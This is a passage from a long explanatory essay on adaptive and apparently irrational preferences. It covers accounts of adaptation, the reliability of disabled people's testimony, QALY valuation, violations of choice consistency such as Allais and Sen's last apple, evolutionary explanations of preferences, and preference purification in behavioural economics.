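Much depends on how demanding the reflection must be. Bruckner admits that someone could reflect and still endorse a circular set of preferences. But he thinks requiring reflection with full information would be too demanding, given the objections that Sobel and Rosati raised against informed-desire tests. Less demanding reflection can also endorse more worrying preferences. A woman whose family has taught her that her hunger matters less than her brothers' may think carefully about eating last and approve of it, because she judges the preference by those same values.

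Ben Colburn argued in 2011 that Elster was right to object to a loss of autonomy but had not explained it properly. On Colburn's account, adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that whatever explains the person's preference could not continue to explain it if she were aware of it. Suppose that Rosa lost interest in flying because it hurt to think about. Her preference passes Colburn's test if she can admit this and still not want to fly. It fails if admitting this would make her want to fly again, because the preference then depends on her not knowing where it came from.

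The test gives the right result for the Stoics, since a Stoic knows why he gave up wanting riches, and knowing this doesn't make him want them again. Ordinary tastes whose causes people have never noticed also pass. A man may like lentil soup because his grandmother used to make it, and he will probably go on liking it when somebody points this out.

Colburn's account is less successful with open domination. Consider a young woman who says that she stopped wanting to go to university because her father would never have allowed it. She hides nothing from herself, and knowing the reason doesn't revive the wish. Her preference passes, although her father has had far more power over her life than the eyesight test had over Rosa's. Colburn can condemn the father for limiting her options, but he can't use covert influence to explain what is wrong with her resulting preference.

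Serene Khader doubts that any account of how preferences form can identify the ones that should worry development workers. In the definition that Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that do not favour that flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it under better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and basic, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics.

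Rosa passes easily, since mechanics can flourish as well as pilots can. She would pass even if she were deceiving herself about why she no longer wants to fly. The woman who eats last fails if she is going hungry. Khader's test is therefore the only one of the four that her preference clearly fails.

But the definition also seems to apply to a mother in a famine who prefers to give her own food to her children. Her preference threatens her health, she formed it in terrible conditions, and she would not have formed it if there had been enough to eat. Yet there is nothing wrong with it. According to Robeyns, Khader warns against mistaking a trade-off between different parts of a person's well-being for an adaptive preference, treating a practical constraint as a psychological problem, and overlooking ways of flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. To avoid these mistakes, Khader wants development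 workers to discuss the preference with the people who have it before deciding that anything needs to change. This is sensible, but it means that we cannot decide such cases by the definition alone.

The tests give different results partly because they serve different purposes. Bruckner wants to know whether Rosa is rational, and her self-deception matters to that question even if it does her no harm. Khader wants to know whom aid workers should be concerned about, and they have no reason to be concerned about a contented mechanic.

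### Is adaptation a red herring?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey concluded in 2017 that adaptation is a red herring, because we can state whatever is wrong with an adaptive preference without mentioning that it is adaptive. The fox, for example, believes something without evidence. The woman who eats last is malnourished, and her family has taught her something false about her own importance.

Adaptation seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to be faulty. If the woman had never lacked food but had always, by temperament, wanted to eat too little, she would be just as malnourished, and her preference would be just as bad for her without any adaptation. When someone gives up a childhood wish to fly by flapping her arms, her preference has adapted, but there is nothing wrong with it.

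Dorsey can accept the reply that adaptation is still a warning sign, as it was in the labourer's case, since a warning sign is useful only because it indicates that something else is wrong.

A better reply starts from a case in which nothing else is wrong with the preference. Suppose a railway station has steps and no ramp. The local wheelchair users gave up on trains long ago, have arranged their lives around driving, and truthfully say that they do not want to go by train. Their beliefs are correct, they would endorse the preference on reflection, and they are flourishing. The railway company argues that it need not build a ramp because surveys show no demand for one.

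The company's argument is bad because the missing ramp produced the lack of demand, and explaining this requires mentioning adaptation. The case is a small version of Elster's case of complete adaptation, in which people's preferences endorse any policy that has been in force for long enough. The fault lies in how the company uses the preference, while Dorsey's list covers only possible faults in the preference itself.

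Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, supports this reply by distinguishing adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. She considers only the first kind irrational. The wheelchair users' preference is of the second kind, so the company may not use it to decide what they are entitled to, but there is no need to tell them that they really want to take the train. Breakey also thinks people can have good reason to act on their adapted preferences while others remain cautious about giving those preferences a role in politics.

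Dorsey could answer that wheelchair users have a right to a ramp whatever anyone wants, and that this is the real objection to the company. That answer would be enough where people have a clear right to something. But a town that must choose between a ramp, a swimming pool and a bus route has to consider demand, and it needs to know which demands its earlier choices have suppressed. So Dorsey seems right about how to judge a person's rationality or welfare, but wrong about using preferences to justify the conditions that produced them.

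### Disability and the dispute over testimony

Most disabled people say that their quality of life is good, and they rate it much higher than non-disabled people expect. Philosophers and psychologists have sometimes dismissed these reports as sour grapes. On this view, a man who can no longer walk tells himself that walking was not so important, so his satisfaction is weak evidence of how bad it is to be paralysed.

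The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued against this since *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains her objection, which applies mainly to accounts like Nussbaum's, on which a preference is adaptive if it is for a worse option. To call the man's satisfaction adaptive in this sense, we must already know that life with his disability is worse, which is what he and his critics disagree about. The critics assume that disability is bad, use that assumption to dismiss testimony that it isn't, and then find no good testimony against it. Barnes concludes that dismissing the testimony requires independent evidence.

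Critics cannot dismiss his preferences just because they changed along with his circumstances. Most people's preferences change when they marry, emigrate or have a child. Parents often say that they would not want their old lives back, and people don't treat them as unreliable for saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that whatever the right criteria are for identifying adaptive preferences, they should apply to disability in the same way as to these other changes.

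The entry also reports attempts to provide the independent evidence, such as the argument that disabilities reduce a person's options and that having fewer options is bad for her. But options are hard to count. The same drinks menu may offer two options (water or something sweet), three (water, juice or soda) or six, depending on how finely we divide it. It is also doubtful that every lost option makes life worse, because people can find most of the important goods in more than one way. A deaf person misses out on music but may get as much from painting as a hearing person gets from both.

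Jeff McMahan argues differently: if each disability were neutral, having all of them together should be neutral too, and nobody believes that. The usual reply is that a person with one disability still has plenty of ways to reach the same goods, while a person with very many may have none. Closing any one of a town's twenty bridges may inconvenience nobody, but closing all twenty cuts the town in two. McMahan's argument shows that disabilities can be very bad in combination, but not how bad a single one is, so it gives us little reason to disbelieve the man who cannot walk.

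Philosophers have also had to correct their own ideas about what a good life requires. Nussbaum's early lists of capabilities included the exercise of the five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she replaced this with the ability to use the senses in any combination. A blind woman who is content without sight has a deformed preference under the earlier list but not under the later one. The change supports Barnes, because the earlier list was wrong about the blind woman's life.

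Even so, the encyclopedia entry describes a 2023 literature review by Avram Hiller in which most studies found that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower for certain disabilities. Hiller argues that discrimination does not explain the whole gap, but he also found strong support for the claim that most disabled people lead good lives. A critic who rejects disabled people's reports as adapted cannot consistently use them to show that disability is bad.

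The effect of adaptation also depends on what has adapted. Someone who becomes disabled may learn new skills, change her goals and the people she compares herself with, or get used to unpleasant experiences. Learning to cook from a wheelchair improves her life on almost any theory of well-being. Wanting to paint mountains instead of climbing them improves it if well-being is getting what one wants. If she only gets used to pain, hedonists, who measure well-being by pleasant and unpleasant experience, will count that as an improvement because she suffers less, but someone who thinks a good life requires achievement or knowledge may not. Adaptation can therefore make a report of high well-being more accurate, less accurate or neither, depending on the process and on which theory is right.

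Much of the testimony describes people's lives rather than their feelings. The entry quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every twenty minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, painted by mouth, and took a blender to restaurants so she could eat lobster with her friends. A sceptic can discount a statement that she was happy, but would need a different argument to discount her practice or her painting.

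Barnes's objection is weaker against Sen, because he has the independent evidence that critics of disabled people's testimony need. Hunger and untreated illness kill people, and a doctor can establish this without asking anyone whether they are content. But the Stanford Encyclopedia also lists Sen among the philosophers who have rejected subjective measures of well-being because these would allow disabled people to do as well as anyone else. That argument assumes that disability itself makes people worse off, which Barnes disputes.

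### How patients, former patients and the public value a condition

Health services have to decide which treatments to pay for, even though philosophers have not settled this question. Health economists value a condition on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health) and multiply this value by the number of years a patient spends in the condition. The result is expressed in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

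One way to find the value is the time trade-off, in which a researcher asks how many years in perfect health someone would accept in place of ten years with the condition. If the answer is eight, the value is 8/10, or 0.8. Another is the standard gamble, in which the person chooses between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that either restores perfect health or kills her at once. If she is indifferent when the treatment has a 90 per cent chance of success, the value is 0.9.

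How highly people value life with a medical condition depends on whom the researcher asks. *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?* reports a study of colostomy, an operation that makes the bowel empty into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Five groups valued life with a colostomy: patients who had one after rectal cancer, patients who had radiotherapy for the same disease instead, specialist doctors, and two groups of healthy people. Their valuations differed substantially. The patients with colostomies and the doctors, who knew most about the condition, generally valued life with it more highly.

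This pattern has two opposite explanations. Patients may have adapted and now underestimate what they have lost, or healthy people may not know what a colostomy is like. People who used to have a colostomy seem ideally placed to decide between these explanations, because they have lived with and without one and no longer need to make the best of it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, surveyed by post 100 people whose colostomies had been reversed and 95 who still had theirs. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than the current patients did, and about as much as people who had never had one.

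Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients did not remember life with a colostomy accurately. They may have inferred what it was like from the same theory that healthy people have about how colostomies affect people's lives, in which case their own experience did little to inform their answers. This could explain why the two groups of patients differed without assuming that the current patients were deceiving themselves and the former patients had come to their senses.

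The study does not rule out other explanations. The two groups may have differed from the start, since surgeons reverse some colostomies and not others. Patients who expected a reversal may never have adapted, much as people in the experiments on restrictive policies resented a restriction more while it might still fall through. Or the former patients may have remembered correctly but come to value a normal body more once they had one again, which raises Elster's problem of telling learning from habituation.

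The gap between patients and the public is sometimes modest, as it was in a comparison of the average values that men with prostate cancer, men at risk of it and members of the general public gave to various states of the disease. The table gives each group's lowest and highest average values, and the average value of participants' own current health on a standard questionnaire.

| Group | Number of men or participants | Lowest value for a disease state | Highest value for a disease state | Own current health |
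|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 43 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| At risk | 40 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| General public | 49 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The patients again gave higher values than the public, by 0.14 at the bottom of the range and 0.04 at the top. Each group had fewer than fifty people, so these differences are only rough estimates.

Economists usually take their values from the general public, on the grounds that patients are more likely to be biased and that the public pays for the treatment. Barnes's objection applies to the first reason, which assumes that patients' higher values are the mistaken ones, although the public has to guess what patients know from experience.

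When patients report that they have adapted well, using their values instead of the public's weakens the case for curing them and strengthens the case for keeping them alive. Suppose that a treatment would cure someone in the worst of these states, giving her ten years of perfect health instead of ten years of illness. The cure is worth 10 × (1 − 0.32) = 6.8 QALYs by the public's values, but only 10 × (1 − 0.46) = 5.4 by the patients'. If the treatment instead saved her life and left her in the same state for ten years, it would be worth 3.2 QALYs by the public's values and 4.6 by the patients'.

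A health service would overcount benefits if, out of generosity, it used the public's values for cures and patients' values for saving lives. Saving the patient's life would be worth 4.6 QALYs and curing her afterwards another 6.8. The total would be 11.4 QALYs for ten years of perfect health, which are worth 10 by definition.

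## Preferences that look irrational until the agent's ends are known

An explanatory model of behaviour has to include every preference that regularly affects what people do, however odd it is and however they came by it. An evaluative model, which describes what is good for people or what others owe them, may discount some of those preferences. For example, a station manager forecasting next month's ticket sales must take into account wheelchair users' lack of interest in trains, or his forecast will be too high. But the railway company should not use that lack of interest as an excuse for having no ramp.

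Two preferences can seem to conflict only because a modeller has overlooked something the person cares about. A modeller who turns an explanatory model into an evaluative one by deleting whatever looks irrational may then delete a preference that was not a mistake. This can happen when the modeller looks only for inconsistencies and assumes that one of any two conflicting preferences must be wrong, instead of asking, as Harsanyi and Brandt did, what the person would want if she knew more.

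### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his example of a guest at a dinner table who can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or take nothing (x). She behaves decently and takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken one. Write C(S) for what she chooses from the feasible set S. Then

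C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

These choices violate condition α, a standard requirement that anything a person chooses from a larger set must also be among her choices from any smaller set that contains it. The requirement sounds reasonable for Jill, whose choice between a banana and an apple shouldn't depend on whether the shop has bread. But the guest switches from taking an apple to taking nothing because the other apple is gone.

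A modeller who knows nothing about table manners might decide that one of her choices was a mistake. If he ignores her refusal, he will conclude that she prefers an apple to nothing and predict that she will take the last one next time. If he ignores her acceptance, he will conclude that she doesn't care for apples, and a host who believes him will stop buying them. Either ranking is consistent, but both leave out that she wants an apple and also wants to be polite.

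Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of pairs (S, w), each of which forbids choosing w from the set S. If x is taking nothing and y is taking a particular apple, the guest's norm has one pair, ({x, y}, y), which forbids taking y when it is the only apple. She must choose a permitted option that is at least as good as every other permitted option. With one apple in the basket, the norm permits only x, so she takes nothing. With two, it permits everything, so she takes the apple she likes better. Both choices are consistent with always preferring an apple to nothing.

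This treats politeness as a rule that never gives way, but a very hungry guest might take the last apple. We can allow for that by counting rudeness as part of the outcome, which makes politeness one of her ends, to be weighed against the others. Suppose an apple is worth 3 to her, taking nothing is worth 0, and the embarrassment of taking the last of anything is worth −5. She leaves the last apple, because 3 − 5 = −2, which is less than 0, but she takes one if there are two. If she is so hungry that an apple is worth 8, she takes the last one, because 8 − 5 = 3.

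The same formal violation can arise for a different reason. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about her host from the extra option. If she had heard about the cocaine from a neighbour, she would have stayed at home even if the host had offered only tea. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse. Perhaps he thinks that a kitchen that makes mousse must be good with chocolate, which would explain a switch that may seem confused.

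### Savage and the half-million dollars

Unlike Sen's guest, people choosing between gambles don't know exactly what they will get. Under the standard theory, they should choose the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The sizes of the utilities therefore matter as well as their order.

The statistician Leonard Savage presented axioms for this theory at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. During a lunch break the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated one of his own axioms, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Slovaronline's dictionary entry *Allais paradox* gives a version in dollars. Each gamble works like a lottery in which the organizer draws one of 100 numbered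 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain. Many of them also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because a 10 per cent chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. Savage gave the same answers. Let u be the utility of each amount of money. The preference for Gamble 1 means that

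u($500,000) > 0.1 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.1 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

The preference for Gamble 4 means that

0.1 u($2,500,000) + 0.9 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) leaves

0.1 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000).

This is the reverse of the earlier result, so no utilities for the three amounts of money can produce both preferences.

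Savage reversed his preference between Gambles 3 and 4. Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever he takes, so he thought they should not affect his choice. The remaining tickets pay the same in Gamble 3 as in Gamble 1, and the same in Gamble 4 as in Gamble 2. He wrote that in doing so he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original answer. *The Noble Savage* (2010), a blog post, quotes him admitting that in one important sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", though he thought that in a subtler sense they could be.

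Whether he corrected an error or gave up one of his ends depends on what he cared about besides money. Suppose Nadia would reproach herself bitterly if she ended up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed $500,000. For her, drawing ticket 1 in Gamble 2 would bring regret as well as no money. Let $0 be worth 0 to her, $500,000 worth 1 and $2,500,000 worth 1.5, and let getting nothing after turning down the guaranteed money be worth −5.

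| Gamble | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.11 × 1 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.1 × 1.5 | 0.15 |

Nadia prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and she maximizes expected utility both times. Her preferences are no longer contradictory because the worst outcomes of Gambles 2 and 4 now differ.

This explanation depends on what she regrets. If she takes Gamble 4 and sees the organizer draw ticket 1, she will know that Gamble 3 would have paid her $500,000. If she finds that just as painful, Gamble 4 is worth only 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 to her, and she should prefer Gamble 3. Her original choices make sense only if she especially minds giving up a certainty, or if nobody will show her the ticket. An observer could test the explanation by promising to show her the ticket and seeing whether she changes her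 mind.

If she really feels this way, an adviser who talks her into Gamble 2 for the sake of consistency exposes her to a 1 per cent chance of something she dreads. If she was only dazzled by the word "certain", she may be grateful for the advice. The adviser can't tell from the inconsistency which is true. Savage could also have made his own preferences consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues find his reasoning coherent, but deny that it supports the view that behavioural scientists can identify errors in other people's preferences.

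### Redescription and Broome's reply

Appeals to politeness and regret both restore consistency by describing outcomes in more detail but, as Jack's case showed, enough detail will make any behaviour look consistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses the philosopher John Broome's version of this objection. Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences run in a circle, like Jack's, but he can explain them. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains makes him look cultured.

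If staying at home after turning down Rome (Hᵣ) and staying at home after turning down the mountains (Hₘ) are different outcomes, Maurice can rank all four without a circle:

Hᵣ > Rome > mountaineering > Hₘ.

Redescribing the options can make any set of choices consistent. If the description of each option includes the other options on offer, no option ever appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict. Norms can have the same effect. If a modeller treats every option a person rejected as forbidden, that person's choices count as rational even if she is indifferent between all the options. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden pairs, though they don't consider every such norm desirable. Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" A theory that permits all these moves is compatible with any choices and therefore predicts nothing.

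Broome offers two ways to stop it. The first, which Hausman reported, is to distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent where no such preference would be rational. Under either rule, the guest can distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, because a reasonable person can care about leaving some fruit for others. But suppose she takes the last apple on Tuesdays and refuses it on Wednesdays, and the day is the only reason she can give. Under Broome's rules, that would not clear her of inconsistency. If Wednesday is a fast day in her religion, she does have a reason, so applying the rules requires some knowledge of her life.

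The rules reject some preferences for their content, which is a problem for moderate followers of Hume, who ask only for consistency and true beliefs. Yet Broome argues that without such rules, transitivity places no limit on the choices people can actually make. He concludes that a moderate Humean must either accept any pattern of practical preferences or stop being a Humean.

James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by judging Maurice's preferences by what he cares about. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but didn't care what he was turning down, they are irrational. If he does care, he should be able to say that he would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for another reason. She becomes homesick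 in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Dreier's question about staying at home wouldn't reveal her reason, because her reason concerns Rome. One would have to ask her about every such imaginary comparison, and Mamou thinks even that would only provide evidence of what matters to her.

Mamou holds that decision theory starts from a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, and that assessing whether that description is legitimate is not part of the theory. This view suits an explanatory model better than Broome's rules do. If the guest has an unreasonable horror of eating apples on Wednesdays, a model that leaves out the day will wrongly predict her choices on Wednesdays. Broome's rules are more useful to someone deciding whether the horror is rational, or whether to help her get over it.

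An explanatory model still has to do more than redescribe the choice, and new evidence can show whether it does. If the guest is polite, she should also avoid the largest slice of cake, as a modest person does in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, and be willing to take the last apple when she is alone in her own kitchen. A modeller who says only that she dislikes "taking y when the alternative is x" can't predict either choice. Such evidence rarely leaves just one explanation, and a theorem about inferring goals from behaviour shows how serious this problem can be. But the evidence does distinguish an end she pursues in many situations from one invented to excuse a single choice.

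### Whether evolution discredits a preference

Someone who finds no sensible end behind a preference may look for its cause instead. People tend to value things more once they own them, even when they received them by chance, as in a Cornell experiment with mugs. This endowment effect looks irrational because owning a mug does not improve it. Friedman, in *Should Irrational Preferences Count?*, suggests that the effect evolved to protect property in societies without police or courts, much as animals defend their territory.

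Suppose a basket of fruit is worth 5 to its owner and 5 to a thief, and that each would lose 6 by fighting over it. An owner who values the fruit at 5 will not fight for it, so the thief can take it. An owner who values it at 10 because it is his will fight, and a thief who knows this will stay away, since he would lose 6 to gain something worth 5. The owner keeps his fruit, usually without a fight, because he values it more than a stranger would.

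Friedman asks whether economists should respect a preference that exists because it helped other people reproduce long ago. He is tempted to answer that they obviously should, but first considers a simpler case. A puts cyanide in B's wine while B is looking away, and B says he wants to drink the wine. Hardly anyone would conclude that drinking it is good for B.

The comparison shows that economists can't always take an expressed preference at face value. But B's wish rests on a false belief and would vanish if somebody warned him, whereas a woman who learns about the evolution of the endowment effect will probably value her mug as much as before, because she had no false beliefs about it. The evolutionary explanation doesn't justify her preference either. Valuing possessions highly may have been useful when owners had to defend them in person, but it may only prevent profitable sales now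 that the police do much of the defending.

*Crime and punishment*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality, applies similar reasoning to punishment. It argues that people want criminals to suffer, as well as wanting less crime. It claims that most people would be upset if prisoners could go in on Friday and come out reformed on Sunday. A commenter pointed out that punishment also deters others, which a harmless weekend would not do. A better test would be a painless treatment that prevented everyone from committing crimes in the future. Someone who still wanted past offenders to suffer would want it for its own sake.

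Other commenters thought the post had drawn too sharp a line between punishing and deterring. One argued that outrage functions to deter crime even if outraged people never think about deterrence, just as animals reproduce without intending to. Another said that people punish because they are built to enjoy it, but that punishment evolved because it deters crime. Both may be right about evolution, but neither account settles whether the wish to punish is a mistake.

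The later post, *Human errors, human values*, shows why. Most readers of the earlier post had agreed that the wish to punish evolved to reduce crime, that people can now reduce crime more effectively by reasoning about it, and that preferring to punish is therefore an error. But the desire for sex evolved for reproduction, and people could reproduce more efficiently than by going out to bars every evening for ten years. If the argument about punishment were sound, the desire for sex would be an error too.

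The argument confuses what a desire did for people's ancestors with what a person is trying to achieve. A couple who use contraception are not failing to get what they want. One commenter instead proposed a symmetry test, under which people who respond differently to two exactly analogous situations are making an error and should choose one response for both. This may help when cases differ only trivially, but someone has to judge which differences are trivial, as Broome's rules also require, and which response to keep.

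There are other reasons to disregard a wish to see criminals suffer. Harsanyi would presumably exclude it from social utility if it came from malice, regardless of how malice evolved. But a legislator who also ignores it when predicting how voters will respond to a painless treatment for criminals may get the prediction wrong.

### Ends a person does not know she has

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, by Wei Dai, describes an imaginary agent that, unlike the polite guest, could not explain itself if asked. Its unconscious part, the "master", wants health, sex, status and power, but has no direct control over what the agent does. Its conscious part, the "slave", controls speech and action, and wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the master has made it want. The master steers the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing its ends.

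For example, the unconscious part might produce an obsession with number theory as a way to gain status among mathematicians. The agent then sincerely says she loves mathematics for its own sake. If circumstances change, she may suddenly find mathematics a waste of time and go into politics to help others, without knowing why her interests have shifted. The model also explains how someone can honestly seek power for altruistic reasons and lose her altruism once her power is secure. Wei Dai offers it as a toy model that captures only some features of human preferences, and it leaves out weakness of will.

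Suppose a modeller lists only this agent's explicit preferences, which are pleasure, freedom from pain and number theory. The list omits status, so he can't explain why she leaves mathematics for politics. It also omits health, because in this model the conscious part has no basic desire for health and avoids injury only because injury hurts. If an adviser gave her a drug that abolished pain, it would satisfy her explicit wish but remove much of what had protected her health.

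Wei Dai considers three answers to whose preferences should count. The first treats the agent as a whole, so that the unconscious ends are the real ones and number theory is only a means to them. The second counts only the conscious part, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally. But the conscious part's ends keep changing, so the result would depend on when somebody asked. A commenter replies that people often value what they came to want by accident, as when they fall in love, and usually still want it on reflection. The third is a compromise between the two parts, which Wei Dai associates with the economist Robin Hanson but finds hard to justify.

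A modeller needs both sets of ends to predict what the agent will do. Her interest in number theory helps predict how she will spend the afternoon, and her desire for status helps predict that she may one day give up number theory. The evaluative question is harder. Suppose someone offers her a famous professorship on condition that she never does mathematics again. Accepting would satisfy her unconscious desire for status, but she would say that she had lost what she cared about most. Replying that she only ever wanted status would repeat the mistake about sex and reproduction, unless part of her is pursuing status now.

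Wei Dai's commenters disagreed about that. One took the master to be evolution, in which case status explains why her ancestors had certain tendencies, but she has no more reason to pursue it than the couple using contraception has to reproduce. The same commenter thought an unconscious mind seeking status would be unlikely to choose mathematics, and another added that too few people gain status from mathematics to explain how much talent goes into it. On this view, her obsession is more likely a side effect of a general tendency to pay attention to whatever society encourages.

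As evidence, one could check whether her enthusiasm rises and falls with her reputation even when the mathematics stays equally interesting. If it does, somebody could tell her. She might then lose interest in number theory, or keep it as Amy kept her tennis. She might also decide that she does want recognition and make it one of her explicit preferences.

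## Preference purification in behavioural economics

Until the 1980s, most economists agreed that they could use people's choices to judge whether a policy made them better off. According to Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, they assumed that each person had complete and consistent preferences, did not change them with irrelevant details of the situation, and revealed them by choosing. This method no longer works if preferences are context-dependent, meaning that a person's ranking of the same options changes with how the choice is framed or what else is on offer. The economist then has two rankings for one person and needs to know which to use.

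Much of the early evidence of inconsistent preferences came from surveys that asked people how much they valued things nobody sells, such as a cleaner environment or a lower risk of accidents. Their answers depended on how the researchers put the question. Many economists thought this happened because the questions were hypothetical, but experimenters then found the same inconsistencies when people made real choices between ordinary goods. From about 2001, several economists proposed treating the inconsistencies as biases or errors and reconstructing the preferences a person would have shown without them. Hausman later named this approach preference purification.

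### Mugs and snacks

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada into three groups. Sellers each received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and marked, for each of the same amounts, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

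A seller and a chooser have the same options, since each will go home with either a mug or a sum of money. Yet sellers valued the mug at more than twice as much as choosers did. Buyers valued it about as much as choosers, so the gap between sellers and buyers came mostly from reluctance to give up a mug rather than reluctance to spend money. A repeat of the experiment with 117 students at another university, who could see the price tags on the mugs, gave median valuations of $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

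The students do not seem to have misunderstood how trading works. When Kahneman and colleagues had people trade tokens with a fixed cash value, the median buying and selling prices were identical. In another experiment, the researchers drew the price of the mug at random, so that nobody could gain by asking for too much or offering too little. The median seller still wanted $5.75, while the median buyer offered $2.25.

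Each student belonged to only one group, so none contradicted herself. But the groups were random, so a typical seller would probably have answered like a chooser if she had been one. Call this typical student Clara, and suppose she would value the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. Being told "this mug is yours" rather than "you may have this mug" seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that the difference seems irrational in this sense, but point out that we cannot tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

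Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, found a similar problem in Amsterdam workplaces. They offered employees a free snack a week in advance, with a choice of apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most of them would be hungrier. The researchers also told each person which of these two times the snack would arrive. Each of the four combinations had 50 people, and the table gives the number who ordered something unhealthy.

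| Time of delivery | Chose after lunch | Chose in late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 13 | 22 |
| Late afternoon | 27 | 39 |

People who expect to be hungry have a reason to order something filling, so the difference between the rows is easy to defend. The difference between the columns is harder to defend, because someone's hunger on the day she orders does not affect how hungry she will be a week later.

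At the end of the week, the researchers let everyone choose again and claimed to have no record of the orders. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy, but only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen think that people find it hard to imagine any state of appetite they are not currently in, and they found the effect about equally strong in both directions. A person who orders an apple just after lunch may therefore have failed to imagine being hungry, so the mistake could be the apple rather than the chocolate bar, even though apples are healthier.

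They instead attribute the last-minute switching to the extra weight that people give to the present. In their example, a healthy snack brings 25 units of utility in the period when someone eats it and 200 in the next, while an unhealthy one brings 100 in each. Suppose people give future utility half the weight of present utility. When they choose just before eating, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. When they choose in advance, all the utilities are halved, so the healthy snack is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. The formula reproduces the switch from fruit to chocolate, but it gives no way to tell whether the extra weight on the present is an error or whether people underrate immediate pleasures when planning ahead.

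Some inconsistent choices do contain an obvious mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under different tariffs. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same amount of electricity has chosen badly, because the cheaper tariff is better whatever the household's tastes. Beliefs about probability can also be wrong. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed inferring a person's beliefs from his bets. If a man would rather win $10 on heads than $10 on tails, he evidently thinks heads is more likely. If the coin is fair, he is wrong, and one can work out what he would have chosen with the right odds. Neither method helps with Clara, because nothing outside her own judgment determines how many dollars a mug is worth to her.

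### What people would choose with perfect attention and self-control

Richard Thaler, one of the economists who ran the mug experiments, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the best-known form of purification in a 2003 article and their 2008 book *Nudge*. They imagine a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director can't just give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices depend on where she puts the food, and she has to put something at the front. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange the food to make the customers best off, while leaving every dish available. They call this policy libertarian paternalism and such an arrangement a nudge.

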